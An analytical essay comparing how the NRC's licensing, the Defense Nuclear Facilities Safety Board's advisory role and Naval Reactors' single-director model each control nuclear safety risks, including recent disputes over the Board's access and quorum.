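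A test based on purpose gives the sponsor some influence over the result, because the same reactor can be an experiment, a demonstration of a future product or, often, both. The 11 projects that the Energy Department chose for its pilot program in 2025 are close to the line between the two, since the companies building them hope to sell reactors later. Section 202 also leaves the military exemption in place. The 1974 Act met "no way round" least well of the six conditions of a veto.

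### How a license stops a reactor

Licensing gives the NRC a great deal of power over the projects it does cover. Willfully building or running a reactor without a license or a legal exemption is a crime, so the owner has to go to the NRC first.

Gross describes the procedure that the NRC took over from the AEC. A utility first had to apply for a construction permit, with an environmental report and a preliminary safety analysis that explained the design and how the plant would cope with accidents. The NRC could grant the permit only if it found "reasonable assurance" that the utility could build and run the plant at that site without undue risk to the public.

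The regulatory staff then spent about a year reviewing the application. They could ask for missing calculations or better evidence, and a company that wanted its permit had good reason to change the design when they objected. Licensing has much of its practical effect at this stage, long before anyone votes. Critics pointed out that by the time of the public hearing, the staff had usually settled their differences with the company and decided to support the permit, so they appeared there as the company's ally.

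The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, which had up to 15 members from outside the government, made a separate review. As in the Fermi case, it could only advise. Its published letter could embarrass the NRC for ignoring a warning, but a single worried member could not block a permit.

The next step was a hearing before a three-member licensing board, made up of a lawyer experienced in such proceedings and, usually, two technical experts. Every construction permit required a hearing, even when nobody opposed the plant. People who could show that the plant affected their interests could take part as intervenors. They had to specify the issues they wanted to raise, and could then offer evidence and cross-examine witnesses on the same terms as the company. Intervenors often lacked the money and expertise to use those rights effectively.

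The five commissioners could review the board's decision, and a federal appeals court could then review theirs. The commissioners decide by majority vote, and the law requires at least three to be present. They do not vote on every license. Under the U.S. Code, the director of the NRC's reactor office performs the licensing functions they delegate and can report to them directly. The commissioners appoint the director and can remove him or her.

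After the accident at Three Mile Island, President Carter's 1980 reorganization plan put the chairman in charge of managing the staff, while the full Commission kept the power to make policy and rules and to decide individual cases. Carter's first version left some doubt about whether the other four commissioners would hear everything they needed, and without that information their votes would be a weak safeguard. He amended it to require the chairman to keep them "fully and currently informed".

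A utility with a construction permit still needed an operating license. The staff and the advisory committee examined the finished design, but at this stage the NRC had to hold a hearing only if someone whose interests were affected asked for one. By then the utility had spent most of the money, so the 1974 split did not remove the weakness that the Fermi case had exposed. In 1989 the NRC began offering a combined license, which settles most safety questions before construction. Before loading fuel, the owner must still show that it has built the plant as promised.

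The NRC keeps control over a plant after licensing it. Inspectors check whether the plant is following its license, and since the late 1970s the NRC has stationed some of them at the plants full time. After Three Mile Island, Congress ordered the NRC to set up an uninterrupted voice link to every licensed power reactor. If inspectors find a serious problem, the NRC can demand changes, impose a fine, or suspend or revoke the license. It can make an order effective immediately when public safety requires it, so a reactor can be shut down while its owner contests the order. In 1987 the NRC ordered the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania to shut down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty.

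#### The burden of proof and the cost of silence

In a licensing case the applicant carries the burden of proof, so the applicant should lose if the evidence leaves the board unsure whether the plant would be safe. This rule suits a new technology, where the main problem is often that nobody knows enough. Under a strict license requirement, doubts like those the advisers had about the Fermi reactor should be enough to stop a project.

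Once a plant has its license, the burden of proof shifts to the NRC's staff, who must justify any order they propose against the owner. Outsiders who want a reactor shut down must first persuade the staff to act, and the courts give the agency broad discretion to refuse, as Ralph Nader found.

A company waiting for its first license can't build or run its reactor while the NRC is deadlocked, short of members or slow, but the owner of an existing plant can keep running it under the current license. If the owner has applied for renewal in good time, that license stays in force past its expiry date until the NRC decides. So a licensing requirement protects the public from an indecisive regulator only until the activity begins. After that, delay favors the operator. Delegation complicates this a little, because a director can keep issuing routine approvals while the Commission is unable to act.

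The AEC rarely refused an application outright, and intervenors took this as evidence that the proceedings were a "stacked deck". But a low refusal rate could occur under either a captured agency or an effective one, because companies facing effective review can fix a design, withdraw an application or never submit a bad one. Telling the two apart requires a record of what the reviewers made the applicants change.

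### The conflict that outlived the split

The NRC can refuse a license only on narrow grounds. Under the Atomic Energy Act, it must issue a license once an applicant has met its requirements, and it may not refuse one because the country has enough electricity or because a commissioner dislikes nuclear power. The 1974 Act ended the regulator's duty to promote reactors, but the NRC still has to choose between more certainty and more speed. It must decide how much evidence is enough for "reasonable assurance", and every extra year of review costs the applicant money.

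The NRC describes the AEC's old aim as protecting the public "without imposing excessive requirements that would inhibit the growth of the industry". Fifty years after the split, Congress returned to almost the same idea in the ADVANCE Act, a law to speed the deployment of new reactors, which President Biden signed on July 9, 2024. The Act gave the NRC a year to rewrite its mission statement to specify that licensing would be "efficient" and would not "unnecessarily limit" nuclear energy or its benefits to society, in the words quoted by the NRC's lawyers.

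The office of the NRC's executive director proposed cautious wording, which Exchange Monitor (2024) published. It began with the NRC's familiar duty to provide reasonable assurance of adequate protection, then added a sentence about working efficiently and without unnecessary limits. The commissioners chose a bolder version. In the text the NRC (2025) announced on January 24, the agency protects public health and safety "by enabling the safe and secure use and deployment" of nuclear technology, "for the benefit of society and the environment".

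David Wright had become chairman days earlier. He and Commissioner Bradley Crowell had proposed this text while Biden was still president. In *Commissioner Wright's Comments on SECY-24-0083*, Wright calls public safety the NRC's "North Star" but warns against becoming "paralyzed chasing absolute safety". He compares reasonable assurance to the strike zone in baseball. Just as an umpire must call a strike on any pitch that passes through the zone, he argues, the NRC must approve any plant that meets the standard, "no more and no less". He denies that this amounts to promotion, because the NRC would not favor particular technologies or pick winners.

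The outgoing chair accepted much of this but wanted different wording. Hanson (2025), in *Chair Hanson's Views on SECY-24-0083*, notes that an early draft of the legislation would have amended the 1974 Act, but Congress chose to change only the mission statement. He takes "not unnecessarily limit" to mean that the NRC should avoid needless limits, not that it should help the industry, and that some limits are necessary. He considers the phrase about benefiting society redundant, because the NRC has no authority to weigh such benefits when deciding whether protection is adequate. He also doubts that the phrase will remain suitable, since ideas of what benefits society change quickly.

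Critics outside the agency saw a return to the AEC. *Rubber Stamp?*, a July 2025 opinion article in RTO Insider, calls the ADVANCE Act's wording promotional and says it echoes the conflict of interest that led Congress to abolish the AEC. The article argues that untested reactor designs need more scrutiny than familiar ones, and that an accident would destroy the public confidence the industry depends on. It also objects to White House pressure, which is a separate problem from the wording of the mission statement.

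The industry welcomed the change. At an NRC hearing in March 2025, Nader Mamish of the reactor maker Westinghouse praised the goal of "enabling, rather than encumbering" the safe use of nuclear power, according to the American Nuclear Society's *“The time is now” to advance US nuclear*.

Hanson and Wright have the stronger legal argument, because a mission statement can't lower the standard of adequate protection and the ADVANCE Act didn't change that standard. The critics have a stronger case that the statement will change how reviewers act, and its supporters largely agree. Wright presented it as the first step in changing the NRC's culture, and the NRC later told Congress that it was pursuing "essential agencywide cultural reform" to satisfy both the ADVANCE Act and a 2025 presidential order. The two sides still disagree about whether reviewers had been too cautious before.

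The new wording matters most when the evidence is incomplete, as it usually is for a new design. A reviewer choosing between asking for another test and accepting the company's analysis now works for an agency whose mission includes deployment. Today's commissioners still have no reactors to build and no budget for developing them, unlike Commissioner Vance when he voted on the Fermi reactor. But that separation gives less protection if the NRC comes to judge its success by how many reactors it licenses.

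## The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board and the power to advise

Congress created the Safety Board in 1988 as a board of experts to advise the Secretary of Energy on the safety of the weapons plants. The Secretary would have to answer the board's advice in public but would still make the decisions. The NRC had by then been licensing commercial reactors for thirteen years, and Congress could have extended licensing to the weapons plants.

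### The case for advice

Congress relied heavily on the quality of the Board's members. A 2009 Library of Congress report, cited by GAO, argued that the Board's power depends on their eminence and ability. The five seasoned experts were expected to act as honest brokers of technical information and give Congress an unbiased account of the weapons complex. The Board's statute reserves the seats for civilians who are respected experts in nuclear safety. No more than three may belong to the same political party, and none may work for the Energy Department or its contractors or have a significant financial relationship with them.

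A board of this kind can also look beyond the violations that an enforcement inspector checks for. The Board has to judge whether the department's standards are good enough, and it can investigate a practice that might harm workers or the public even if no rule forbids it. Because it can't order a change, it has to persuade engineers who know their plants well, which gives it a strong reason to get the technical details right.

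The other main argument is that a regulator with the power to close Pantex could interrupt work on the country's warheads without answering for the state of the arsenal. Under the 1988 law, the Secretary answers for both production and safety, and can't blame a shutdown or an accident on someone else's decision. Energy Department officials still defend this principle. In a March 2026 memorandum, which the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (2026) attached to a letter of protest, they wrote that the Secretary must keep "all decision-making and action authority" as owner and operator.

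The AEC's lawyers had argued much the same in 1956, and Congress abandoned that argument for commercial reactors in 1974. It kept the single decision-maker for the weapons plants but added outside critics with a right to see the evidence.

Supporters of the Board say this has worked. The Alliance for Nuclear Accountability, a coalition of groups from communities near nuclear sites, claims that past recommendations saved millions of dollars by preventing accidents and giving the department reasons to change or cancel buildings (Shetty, 2025, *U.S. Weapons Complex Safety Board at Risk*). The claim about accidents is hard to check because they didn't happen. The savings on buildings seem more plausible, since changing a drawing costs much less than changing a finished plant.

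By 1997 the department itself had proposed to put its defense plants under outside regulators. Congress told the Board to compare that plan with its own role and to include the cost of regulation by the NRC, according to the notes to the U.S. Code's *Establishment*. The proposal was never carried out, and the Board remained an adviser.

### The procedure and its time limits

A formal recommendation starts a sequence of duties, which the U.S. Code's *Board recommendations* (2023) sets out.

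| Step | Who acts | Time limit |
|---|---|---|
| Send a draft with findings and supporting data | Board | At least 30 days before the final version |
| Comment on the draft (optional) | Secretary | 30 days, or longer if the Board agrees |
| Send the final recommendation, then publish it | Board | Publication must be prompt; the public then has 30 days to comment |
| Accept or reject it, in whole or in part | Secretary | 45 days after publication; the Board may allow up to 45 more |
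| After a rejection, reaffirm or revise the recommendation | Board | None |
| Make a final decision, publish the reasons and report them to Congress | Secretary | 30 days after hearing from the Board |
| Send a plan for carrying out the accepted parts | Secretary | 90 days after publishing the final decision, or 135 with an explanation to Congress |
| Complete the plan | Secretary | One year, or longer with a report to Congress |

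If the Secretary accepts a recommendation in the first answer and nobody asks for more time, these limits add up to about a year and a half from the draft recommendation to the finished work. The law does not suspend the hazardous activity in the meantime.

Congress added the draft stage in January 2013. It lets the department correct mistakes before the Board publishes them, but it also lets the department argue for softer wording before the public knows there is a dispute.

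A Secretary who rejects a recommendation twice has to explain why to six congressional committees. The Board can't appeal, and the committees don't have to vote. The consequences for the Secretary are therefore political, and they depend on how many people notice the rejection. They are weaker for secret work, because the statute's duty to publish does not cover classified information.

Even after accepting a recommendation, the Secretary can decline to carry it out if the budget makes it impracticable or if it would affect the department's ability to meet the year's requirements for the nuclear weapons stockpile. Congress thus let the Secretary put production ahead of safety advice. The Secretary must report any such decision to the president and the committees, but does not need their approval.

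The Board follows a separate procedure for an "imminent or severe threat" to public health and safety. It skips the draft and sends its recommendation to the Secretary of Energy and the president at the same time, with a copy to the Secretary of Defense. The Secretary of Energy then gives the president an opinion on it, and the president decides. The Board must promptly publish the recommendation and send it to Congress, and the president must promptly tell the congressional committees the decision and the reasons for it. But the law sets no deadline for the president's decision, and the plant can keep running until it is made.

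Congress gave the Board much more power to investigate than to make changes. The Board can bind the Secretary in only one way, by requiring reports from the department, including classified ones, on any subject within its work. It can also station inspectors at the plants, subpoena witnesses and evidence, and ask a federal court to enforce the subpoenas.

### Recommendations and letters

The Board rarely uses the formal procedure. Its four most recent recommendations date from 2019 to January 2024. The department accepted three and rejected one, and it has finished carrying out only one of the three.

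The finished recommendation, 2019-1, which the Board issued on February 20, 2019, concerned accidents at Pantex that the plant's safety controls did not cover. The department reported in January 2024 that it had completed its plan, and the Board closed the case on January 30, 2025. The case took almost six years under a procedure that sets one year for the work, though the department says these safety problems are usually too complex to settle in a year.

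In Recommendation 2020-1, issued on February 21, 2020, the Board asked for clearer and stronger nuclear safety rules throughout the Department of Energy. The department's plan had 17 milestones, and it completed 11 of them before October 2024. The most important remaining milestone was a new order on how each plant must analyze its hazards and choose its controls. Experts from industry, the department and the Board had helped draft the order, which was due on December 27, 2024. The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (2026) told Congress in January that the department missed that date and said in May 2025 that it couldn't set a new one until it understood the effects of its reorganization. In its annual report on the Board, the Department of Energy (2026) says it paused work on new standards to comply with executive orders.

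The same pause has held up Recommendation 2023-1, the Board's latest. The Board's staff had found that Los Alamos National Laboratory, in New Mexico, moved radioactive material around the site without analyzing some possible accidents, such as a truck going off a steep cliff. The Board sent the recommendation on January 26, 2024, and the department issued a six-part plan that October. By the end of September 2025, the department had reported delivering one part.

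Four cases are too few to give a reliable success rate, and they leave out most of the Board's work. In fiscal year 2024 the Board sent 20 letters about safety problems, 10 of which required the department to report back. The department answers many of these letters in detail and sometimes changes its plans. In December 2023, for example, the Board questioned a draft order that would have let a facility restart without a readiness review after a shutdown of up to 18 months. The department says it worked with the Board to address the concerns before issuing the final order in September 2024. The Board also warned in 2021 about disused equipment that still contained uranium at the Y-12 plant in Tennessee, and workers there permanently isolated five more systems in fiscal year 2025.

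The department also turns the Board down. In December 2024 the Board asked when older plants would update their safety analyses to a 2014 standard, and the department replied that it had no overall schedule and would decide case by case. Sometimes the two agree on a repair but not on the reason for it. When the Board raised the condition of the hoists used as escape routes from an underground waste repository in New Mexico, officials shared its worry about reliability but denied that there was a safety problem. By then a contractor had repaired one of the shafts, and work on another was to follow.

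The Board is less likely to prevail when its advice competes with production. Los Alamos has to make 30 plutonium pits, the cores of warheads, each year by 2030. In October 2025 the Board published a review of the building where this work takes place. It concluded that the department was putting new capability ahead of safety projects, including some meant to prevent fires after an earthquake, and that parts of the safety case rested on assumptions nobody could verify. The Board has long wanted active ventilation to keep radioactive material inside a building during an accident, but the department prefers passive confinement, which may let some unfiltered air escape.

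### A rejected recommendation at Savannah River

Recommendation 2019-2 shows what the Board can do after the Secretary rejects its advice. It concerned the tritium buildings at the Savannah River Site. In a severe accident, such as a fire started by an earthquake, they could release enough tritium to give people working nearby a significant dose.

A rejected recommendation needs no implementation plan, so the one-year deadline never begins. But the department was already working on safety system upgrades and new analyses, and the Board had the power to require reports on their progress. On October 4, 2023, it used that power to ask for a written account and a briefing every year.

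The department sent a report on May 5, 2025, and briefed the Board on May 29. The next report and briefing were due on April 4, 2026. The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (2026) listed both among the department's overdue items in a report to Congress on July 10.

So the Board still had influence at Savannah River after the rejection. For a while, the department told the Board more about the advice it had rejected than about some of the advice it had accepted. Both results depended on the department's willingness to keep answering, even where the statute required an answer.

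### The first dispute over access, 2018 to 2022

For most of its history the Board had little trouble getting information. Its staff asked for documents or joined meetings, and if a site refused, a Board member took the matter to the Secretary.

In 2018 the department issued Order 140.1, in which it claimed the right to decide what the Board needed to see and to withhold drafts and internal deliberations.

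Congress sided with the Board in a defense law enacted on December 20, 2019. The law changed the Board's right from "ready access" to "prompt and unfettered access", regardless of the hazard category the department had given a building. The department could now refuse access only to people who lacked a clearance or a need for the information, and it had to give written notice of each refusal. Both agencies had to report refusals to Congress twice a year. To protect the department, Congress barred the Board from publishing deliberative material, a rule that makes sense only if the Board is allowed to receive such material.

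The department rewrote its order in June 2020. In October, GAO concluded that the old order had wrongly put the department in charge of the Board's access and that the two agencies were still not working together well. At Congress's direction, the agencies signed a memorandum of understanding on February 17, 2022, and a supplementary agreement a few months later. The agreements covered matters such as which safety meetings the Board's staff could attend and how the department would share drafts of its rules.

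### The memorandum of March 2026

Relations worsened again during 2025. As late as September, Secretary Chris Wright and the head of the NNSA each held a periodic discussion with the Board. But from October, a growing number of the Board staff's requests at NNSA sites went unanswered.

One case, which had begun earlier that year, concerned PULSE, an underground laboratory in Nevada where the NNSA conducts experiments with nuclear material that stop short of a chain reaction. The NNSA was considering an exemption from fire safety requirements, including those for automatic sprinklers and for underground facilities. Its own experts had concluded that an exemption was not technically justifiable. The Board's staff tried for five months to discuss the question, but the NNSA's leaders conditionally approved the exemption before the staff got a meeting. Unlike a licensing body, the Board could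 not hold up the decision until it received an answer, and could only report afterward that it had lost the chance to give timely advice.

In January 2026 the NNSA also began to withdraw access that the Board had been given for years. On March 10 James McConnell of the NNSA and Greg Sosson of the department's cleanup office sent a memorandum with new instructions to all field offices. They told staff to cooperate with the Board within the limits of its legal authority, which they defined narrowly. The Board was to see only standards already in force, and no drafts or deliberative papers. They said it had no authority over buildings that were not defense nuclear facilities, or over the safety of weapons. Anyone who thought a request might exceed the Board's authority was to withhold the information and refer the question to headquarters and its lawyers.

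The officials cited complaints from field offices that the Board's staff were asking for things beyond their jurisdiction. They also said the department had its own duty to protect safety and security, and had to preserve the president's and the Secretary's right to confidential advice. The memorandum added that the Board's staff could not direct changes to operations and that field offices could disregard such directions.

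The department is right that the Board is an advisory body and that many buildings at weapons sites fall outside its statute. Officials may also speak less frankly about an unfinished plan when an outsider is listening. But the Board has the better legal case on the disputed points. The law entitles it to whatever it "considers necessary", and lack of jurisdiction is not one of the two grounds for refusal. The memorandum cites the rule that excludes weapons safety from the Board's functions but omits the next sentence, on the Board's access to weapons information. Congress had already rejected the department's position on deliberative material in 2019. The 2024 discussions about the restart order would be hard to repeat under the new instructions, because the Board would not see the draft.

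On March 11, the day after the memorandum's date, the NNSA stopped supporting the Board's review of the electrical testers at Pantex, for which the Board's staff had requested 33 documents. The NNSA said it needed to decide whether the subject was within the Board's jurisdiction. Four months later, it had not announced a decision.

The Board's acting general counsel sent legal objections to the department on March 18 and asked for a meeting. Lee, by then the Board's only member, wrote to Wright on April 29, asking him to answer those objections and either grant the outstanding requests or formally deny them within 30 days. Wright did not reply. On July 10, Lee reported eight explicit denials to Congress.

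| What the Board asked for | What the NNSA did or said |
|---|---|
| A regular call on safety and operations at all NNSA sites | The call was only for NNSA staff and contractors; the Board received the slides |
| Reports from two Nevada managers, and notices of facilities starting up | Stopped sending them, then resumed with material on other facilities blacked out |
| Schedules for safety analyses in Nevada | Stopped sending them, then supplied one with similar deletions |
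| Weekly highlights from the Y-12 plant | They contained deliberative or pre-decisional information |
| Meetings to plan repairs and new buildings | They were pre-decisional and dealt largely with facilities outside the Board's remit |
| Technical reviews behind two permanent exemptions from safety rules at Pantex | They were strictly for internal use |
| Meetings of the council that plans subcritical experiments | An internal review had decided not to invite the Board |
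| The same council's schedules | They went beyond the Board's mission |

The first two refusals came in January, before the March memorandum gave field offices a general reason to refuse. The most serious refusal probably concerns the Pantex reviews, which contain the technical case for permanently exempting two facilities from basic nuclear safety rules. Without the reviews, the Board can't tell whether that case is sound.

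Lee also listed requests that the department had neither granted nor refused, which she called "constructive denials". By then the department had also ignored several reporting requirements. One required it to respond to a formal investigation of parts that keep nuclear explosives safe while workers handle them at Pantex. After workers questioned the quality checks on those parts, the Board had investigated and proposed 19 improvements.

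The dispute continued after the July report. In late November, Neugeboren found that the Board still lacked full access to the Nevada site. The law requires the department to cooperate, but the Board's usual remedy is to tell Congress, and Congress had not made the department change its position.

### One member and no quorum

The Board had been losing members for years before the latest dispute. It last had all five in 2017. It lost its quorum for the first time in October 2023 and regained it in July 2024, when the Senate confirmed Lee. Six months later the chair, Joyce Connery, finished her service, and the Board lost its quorum again.

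An earlier reform made the shortage of members worse. In 2018 two outside reviews found that quarrels among the members had damaged the Board's work and its staff's morale. Congress responded by tightening the rule that had let members remain after their terms ended until a successor took office. Since December 2020 a member may stay on only if leaving would cost the Board its quorum. When Thomas Summers's term ended in October 2025, the Board already lacked a quorum, so he had to leave.

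Terms also run from when the previous one expired, even if the seat is empty. The White House and the Senate took more than a year to nominate and confirm each of the last two members, and Lee took her seat nearly two years into a five-year term. GAO reports that she can't serve a second term. Unless somebody joins her before October 2027, the Board will have a staff but no members.

Congress relaxed the quorum rule in 2022. According to the Alliance for Nuclear Accountability (2025), the change allows a temporary quorum that lasts one year. GAO says the agency can offer only non-binding advice after that year, which ended in January 2026.

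The Secretary was always free to reject a recommendation, but each one started a sequence of published answers, deadlines and reports to Congress. The Board can no longer issue recommendations, so it can't start that sequence. The emergency route to the president also begins with a recommendation, so it is presumably closed too. Board officials also told GAO that they would be unable to hold hearings, for which the Board can subpoena witnesses.

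The staff still inspect plants and publish their observations. Before he left, Summers delegated to them the power to require reports from the department. In 2025 department officials told GAO that the state of the Board did not affect their daily dealings with it. But by April 2026 some career officials were citing the lack of a quorum as a reason not to answer. Lee replied that the Secretary's duty to cooperate does not depend on how many members the Board has.

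The president must nominate someone within 180 days of the end of a member's term, or explain the delay to the Senate Armed Services Committee and give it a plan. He must then report to the committee every 90 days until he makes a nomination. The Board has sent the White House a list of possible candidates from both parties. The Arms Control Association criticized the delay in nominations in November 2026, but the statute sets no penalty for it.

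### Project Velocity

The Board lost its formal powers while the department was rewriting the rules that the Board is supposed to review. The Arms Control Association, which campaigns for stronger oversight, says the department and the NNSA have launched Project Velocity as they try to produce more weapons. It says the project's purpose "appears to be to weaken safety regulations and oversight" at the plants.

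The Board's 2026 letters to Wright and Congress describe several changes of this kind, though they don't use that name. In August 2025 the acting head of the NNSA set up a team to speed up plutonium pit production. The team's charter included reducing the requirements for safety analyses, simplifying waste policy and reconsidering the controls that prevent accidental chain reactions. The Board also asked for a memorandum whose title refers to removing ALARA from all the department's rules. This principle requires sites to keep radiation doses "as low as reasonably achievable" instead of merely below the legal limit. In May 2026 the department added expiry dates to several of its regulations.

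The department maintains that safety is of the "utmost importance", and simpler rules are not necessarily weaker. The Board complained in 2020 that many of the existing rules were unclear. Congress created the Board to answer technical questions such as whether the new rules protect workers as well as the old ones.

But the department has stopped using the system through which its own safety experts and the Board commented on drafts. By July 2026 it had not given the Board the ALARA memorandum, the draft radiation rules or its completed study of pit production. Under the March instructions, the Board's staff may review a new standard only once it applies at the plants. If they then find a serious flaw, they can write a letter, but the Board can't issue a recommendation that the Secretary would have to answer.

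## Naval Reactors and safety authority inside the program

Naval Reactors needs no license and has no outside safety board. Its director must both supply the reactors that power American submarines and aircraft carriers and keep them safe. The AEC had the same two duties and let its program influence its safety decisions, but Naval Reactors reports that it has never had a reactor accident. Its leaders argue that combining the duties is one reason for that record, because the people who design a reactor remain responsible for it until the Navy scraps it.

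### The case for one responsible person

Hyman Rickover, a Navy engineer, founded the program in 1948 and ran it until 1982. In May 1979, two months after the accident at Three Mile Island, a House subcommittee asked him to explain his approach to safety. Rickover (1979) answered in *Statement of Admiral H. G. Rickover, USN* that government usually divides a technical job among several offices, so that each can blame the next when something fails. Shared responsibility, he said, "really means that no one is responsible". He had therefore arranged to lead the naval reactor work in both the Navy and the AEC.

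Long careers strengthen the argument, because officials who will still be in charge when a part fails gain less by hiding a flaw to meet a deadline than officials who expect to move on in two years. In *Statement of Admiral F. L. “Skip” Bowman*, Bowman (2003) described how this worked when he led the program as Rickover's third successor. His senior managers averaged more than 25 years in the program, and a junior engineer who designed part of a new reactor system might later be responsible for that system at sea. When a problem came up, his staff first identified the technically acceptable solutions, and only then looked for one that fitted the budget and schedule. If they needed more time or money, they asked for it.

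Rickover's favorite example was radiation shielding. People often pressed him to cut it so that new ships could be smaller and lighter. He calculated that removing 100 tons of shielding from a typical submarine would make it only two percent lighter but expose the crew to ten times as much radiation, and he refused. He also said he had stopped work several times to redesign or rebuild equipment, despite the cost and delay.

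Bowman wanted safety to be "mainstreamed", meaning that every designer, supplier and operator would treat it as part of the job. He preferred this to a separate safety department that imposed rules on everyone else. He still kept a small group of full-time safety analysts at headquarters, partly to check that the staff had not come to accept dangerous conditions as normal.

Rickover also had a personal stake in safety. He sailed on the first sea trials of every nuclear ship. He also had many enemies in the Navy, and a serious accident would have given them a reason to get rid of him, according to the foreword to Duncan's official history, *Rickover and the Nuclear Navy* (1990).

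But responsibility can also make people defensive. Rickover warned that those who have put years into a project become possessive and find it hard to admit a mistake. The AEC's commissioners also felt responsible for their reactors. So his argument holds only if the one person in charge also understands the technology, stays long enough to live with the results and has the authority to delay the work.

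### The legal design

Much of Rickover's authority came from his force of personality and his allies in Congress, so it could have disappeared when he left. President Reagan signed Executive Order 12344 on February 1, 1982, to preserve the program's "basic structure, policies, and practices". The order puts a single director in charge of both the Navy and Energy Department parts of the program (Reagan Library, 1982). The director may be a civilian or a naval officer, active or retired, but must have a technical background and experience in naval nuclear propulsion.

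The Secretary of the Navy and the Secretary of Energy each appoint the director to their own department, each with the president's approval. The term is eight years, and the two secretaries can shorten or extend it only if they both agree. An officer who takes the job is nominated for the rank of four-star admiral, and so can argue with the Navy's senior commanders as an equal in rank.

A Navy secretary who is angry about a late submarine can't dismiss the director without the agreement of the energy secretary, who isn't responsible for deploying the fleet. This protection is weaker than for-cause removal in one way, because the secretaries don't have to give a reason and both work for the president.

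The director reports to the Chief of Naval Operations, the Navy's top officer, and may also go directly to the Secretary of the Navy. In the Energy Department, the U.S. Code's *Deputy Administrator for Naval Reactors* makes the director a deputy administrator of the NNSA, who reports to the Secretary of Energy through the NNSA's administrator. But the U.S. Code's *Administrator for Nuclear Security* gives the administrator no authority over the functions the order assigns to the director, so the official who has to produce warheads can't set the safety rules for submarines.

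A president can normally revoke a predecessor's executive order, but revoking the order that sets out the director's powers would take a new statute. Congress provided in October 1984 that the order would remain in force "until changed by law", and repeated the rule in what is now 50 U.S.C. 2406 when it created the NNSA in 1999. In December 2025 it repealed the 1984 provision, by then 50 U.S.C. 2511, and reenacted its wording at 10 U.S.C. 6102 (*Naval Nuclear Propulsion Program*, 2025).

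### How the director can stop a reactor

The director can stop a ship by controlling almost every step that its reactor has to go through before and during service, although the order does not mention this power.

| What the director controls | How this can keep a reactor from running |
|---|---|
| Research, design and specifications | The director can reject a design or require changes before anyone builds it |
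| Procurement | The program can refuse a faulty part, which leaves the plant incomplete |
| Construction, inspection and installation | The director can make a shipyard redo its work |
| Certification and testing | A new or repaired plant has to pass the program's tests before it enters service |
| Operating procedures | The director can restrict how crews run a reactor, on one ship or on a whole class |
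| Maintenance, overhaul and refueling | The director can hold a ship in the yard until the reactor work is right |
| Safety and radiation standards | The director can forbid work that would break them |
| Training, selection and assignment of people | The director can withhold consent to an operator's assignment, and a ship can't run its reactor without qualified operators |
| Disposal | The director decides how to handle a retired reactor, so designers have to plan for its removal from the start |

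Naval Reactors has an unusual degree of control over people for a safety body. Rickover interviewed every officer who wanted to join, and Bowman still did so in 2003. In 1979 Rickover required a year of training before anyone operated a reactor at sea, half in a classroom and half at a working reactor on land. He rejected simulators because students knew their mistakes would have no consequences. He personally approved every decision to drop an officer from the program's nuclear school.

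Rickover also sent his own inspectors to the shipyards. By 1980, according to Duncan, about a dozen engineers spent a week at a yard for each audit, with three of them checking radiation controls. None could work for that yard or socialize with its staff. They traced some jobs from the first work order to the final test, examined X-ray film of welds and watched the yard's own examiners question a worker about a radioactive spill. Rickover later asked the team how they knew the yard had not picked its best people for them to watch. On Friday he arrived to question the yard's commander about the findings, which at one yard included a slow response to a radiation drill and preparations for a refueling job that were behind schedule.

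These inspectors had no reason to protect the shipyard, but they worked for the official who had approved the reactor's design. Naval Reactors can therefore check shipbuilders and crews more independently than it can check itself.

The fleet commands the ships and runs their reactors from day to day, within limits that Naval Reactors sets. The order doesn't specify what happens if the director refuses to approve a reactor and the Chief of Naval Operations insists that the ship must sail. The director can take the dispute to the Secretary of the Navy and, if necessary, the Secretary of Energy. The director's refusal works as a veto against a shipyard or a captain, but it holds against the two secretaries acting together only if they are unwilling to overrule or remove the government's leading expert on the subject.

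### The safety record

The program's leaders usually describe its record in miles and reactor-years, a reactor-year being one reactor in service for a year. The later reactor-year total in this table comes from the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003), and the other figures come from Rickover and Bowman.

| | 1979 | 2003 |
|---|---|---|
| Reactors in the program | 153 | 103 |
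| Reactor-years | More than 1,800 | More than 5,500 |
| Miles traveled | More than 40 million | More than 128 million |
| Reactor accidents reported | None | None |

The Department of Energy's *Powering the Navy* still reports no reactor accident and no release of radioactivity that harmed people or the environment. It also reports that nobody in the program has received more than 5 rem of radiation in a year since 1968, though that became the federal limit only in 1994. Operators now receive on average about a tenth of the dose an ordinary American gets from natural and medical sources.

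This is a very good record, but it can't prove that the risk is as low as zero accidents would suggest. If accidents happened independently at a constant rate of one in every 1,800 reactor-years, there would be about a 5 percent chance of seeing none in 5,500 reactor-years. Miles are a poor measure of reactor risk, since a reactor can have an accident while its ship is tied up at a pier.

Naval Reactors compiles most of these figures itself. It measures radiation doses, monitors the water around its bases and publishes annual reports. The Environmental Protection Agency and state governments conduct their own surveys, which the department says have found no discernible effect on radioactivity in the environment. Those surveys provide a check on leaks, but they can't show how close a reactor came to an accident if no radioactivity was released.

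The definition of an accident also matters. In an abstract of Rickover's 1976 testimony, the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy's *Naval Nuclear Propulsion Program* (1976) refers to accidents that damaged fuel. A failed pump, an unplanned shutdown or a small spill can matter to an engineer but not count under that definition. Some environmental figures also have exclusions. Rickover said that all the program's ships, bases and shipyards together discharged less than two thousandths of a curie of gamma radioactivity a year, but the figure covered only liquids released within 12 miles of shore and excluded tritium.

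The record does not count the loss of two nuclear submarines, the *Thresher* in 1963 and the *Scorpion* in 1968, as reactor accidents. The *Thresher* sank, killing all 129 people aboard. Duncan writes that the inquiry could not determine the immediate cause but exposed an urgent need for better work in the shipyards. One leading explanation was that a pipe leaked and the reactor shut down, which protected its fuel but left the submarine without the power it needed to reach the surface. Two months after the sinking, the Navy set up SUBSAFE, a separate program to prevent flooding, and limited how deep its submarines could go until inspectors had recertified them.

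### The Army's reactors and SL-1

The Army's experience shows that a military program can regulate itself badly. In the 1950s the Army and the AEC jointly developed small reactors for remote bases. One of them, SL-1 in Idaho, was a prototype for a plant that would supply heat and electricity to Arctic radar stations.

On January 3, 1961, three servicemen were reconnecting SL-1's control rods after a shutdown. One of them lifted the central rod about 20 inches, far more than the job required. The power surged within milliseconds, water in the reactor flashed to steam, and the explosion killed all three. Investigators never established why he lifted it so far.

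The design let a single rod start a runaway reaction. Rods had also been sticking for months, and boron strips that helped restrain the reaction had been deteriorating. Responsibility for the plant was split among the government laboratory that had designed it, the AEC, which owned it, a private contractor that operated it, and the armed services, which supplied the crew. This was close to the arrangement that Rickover thought could never work.

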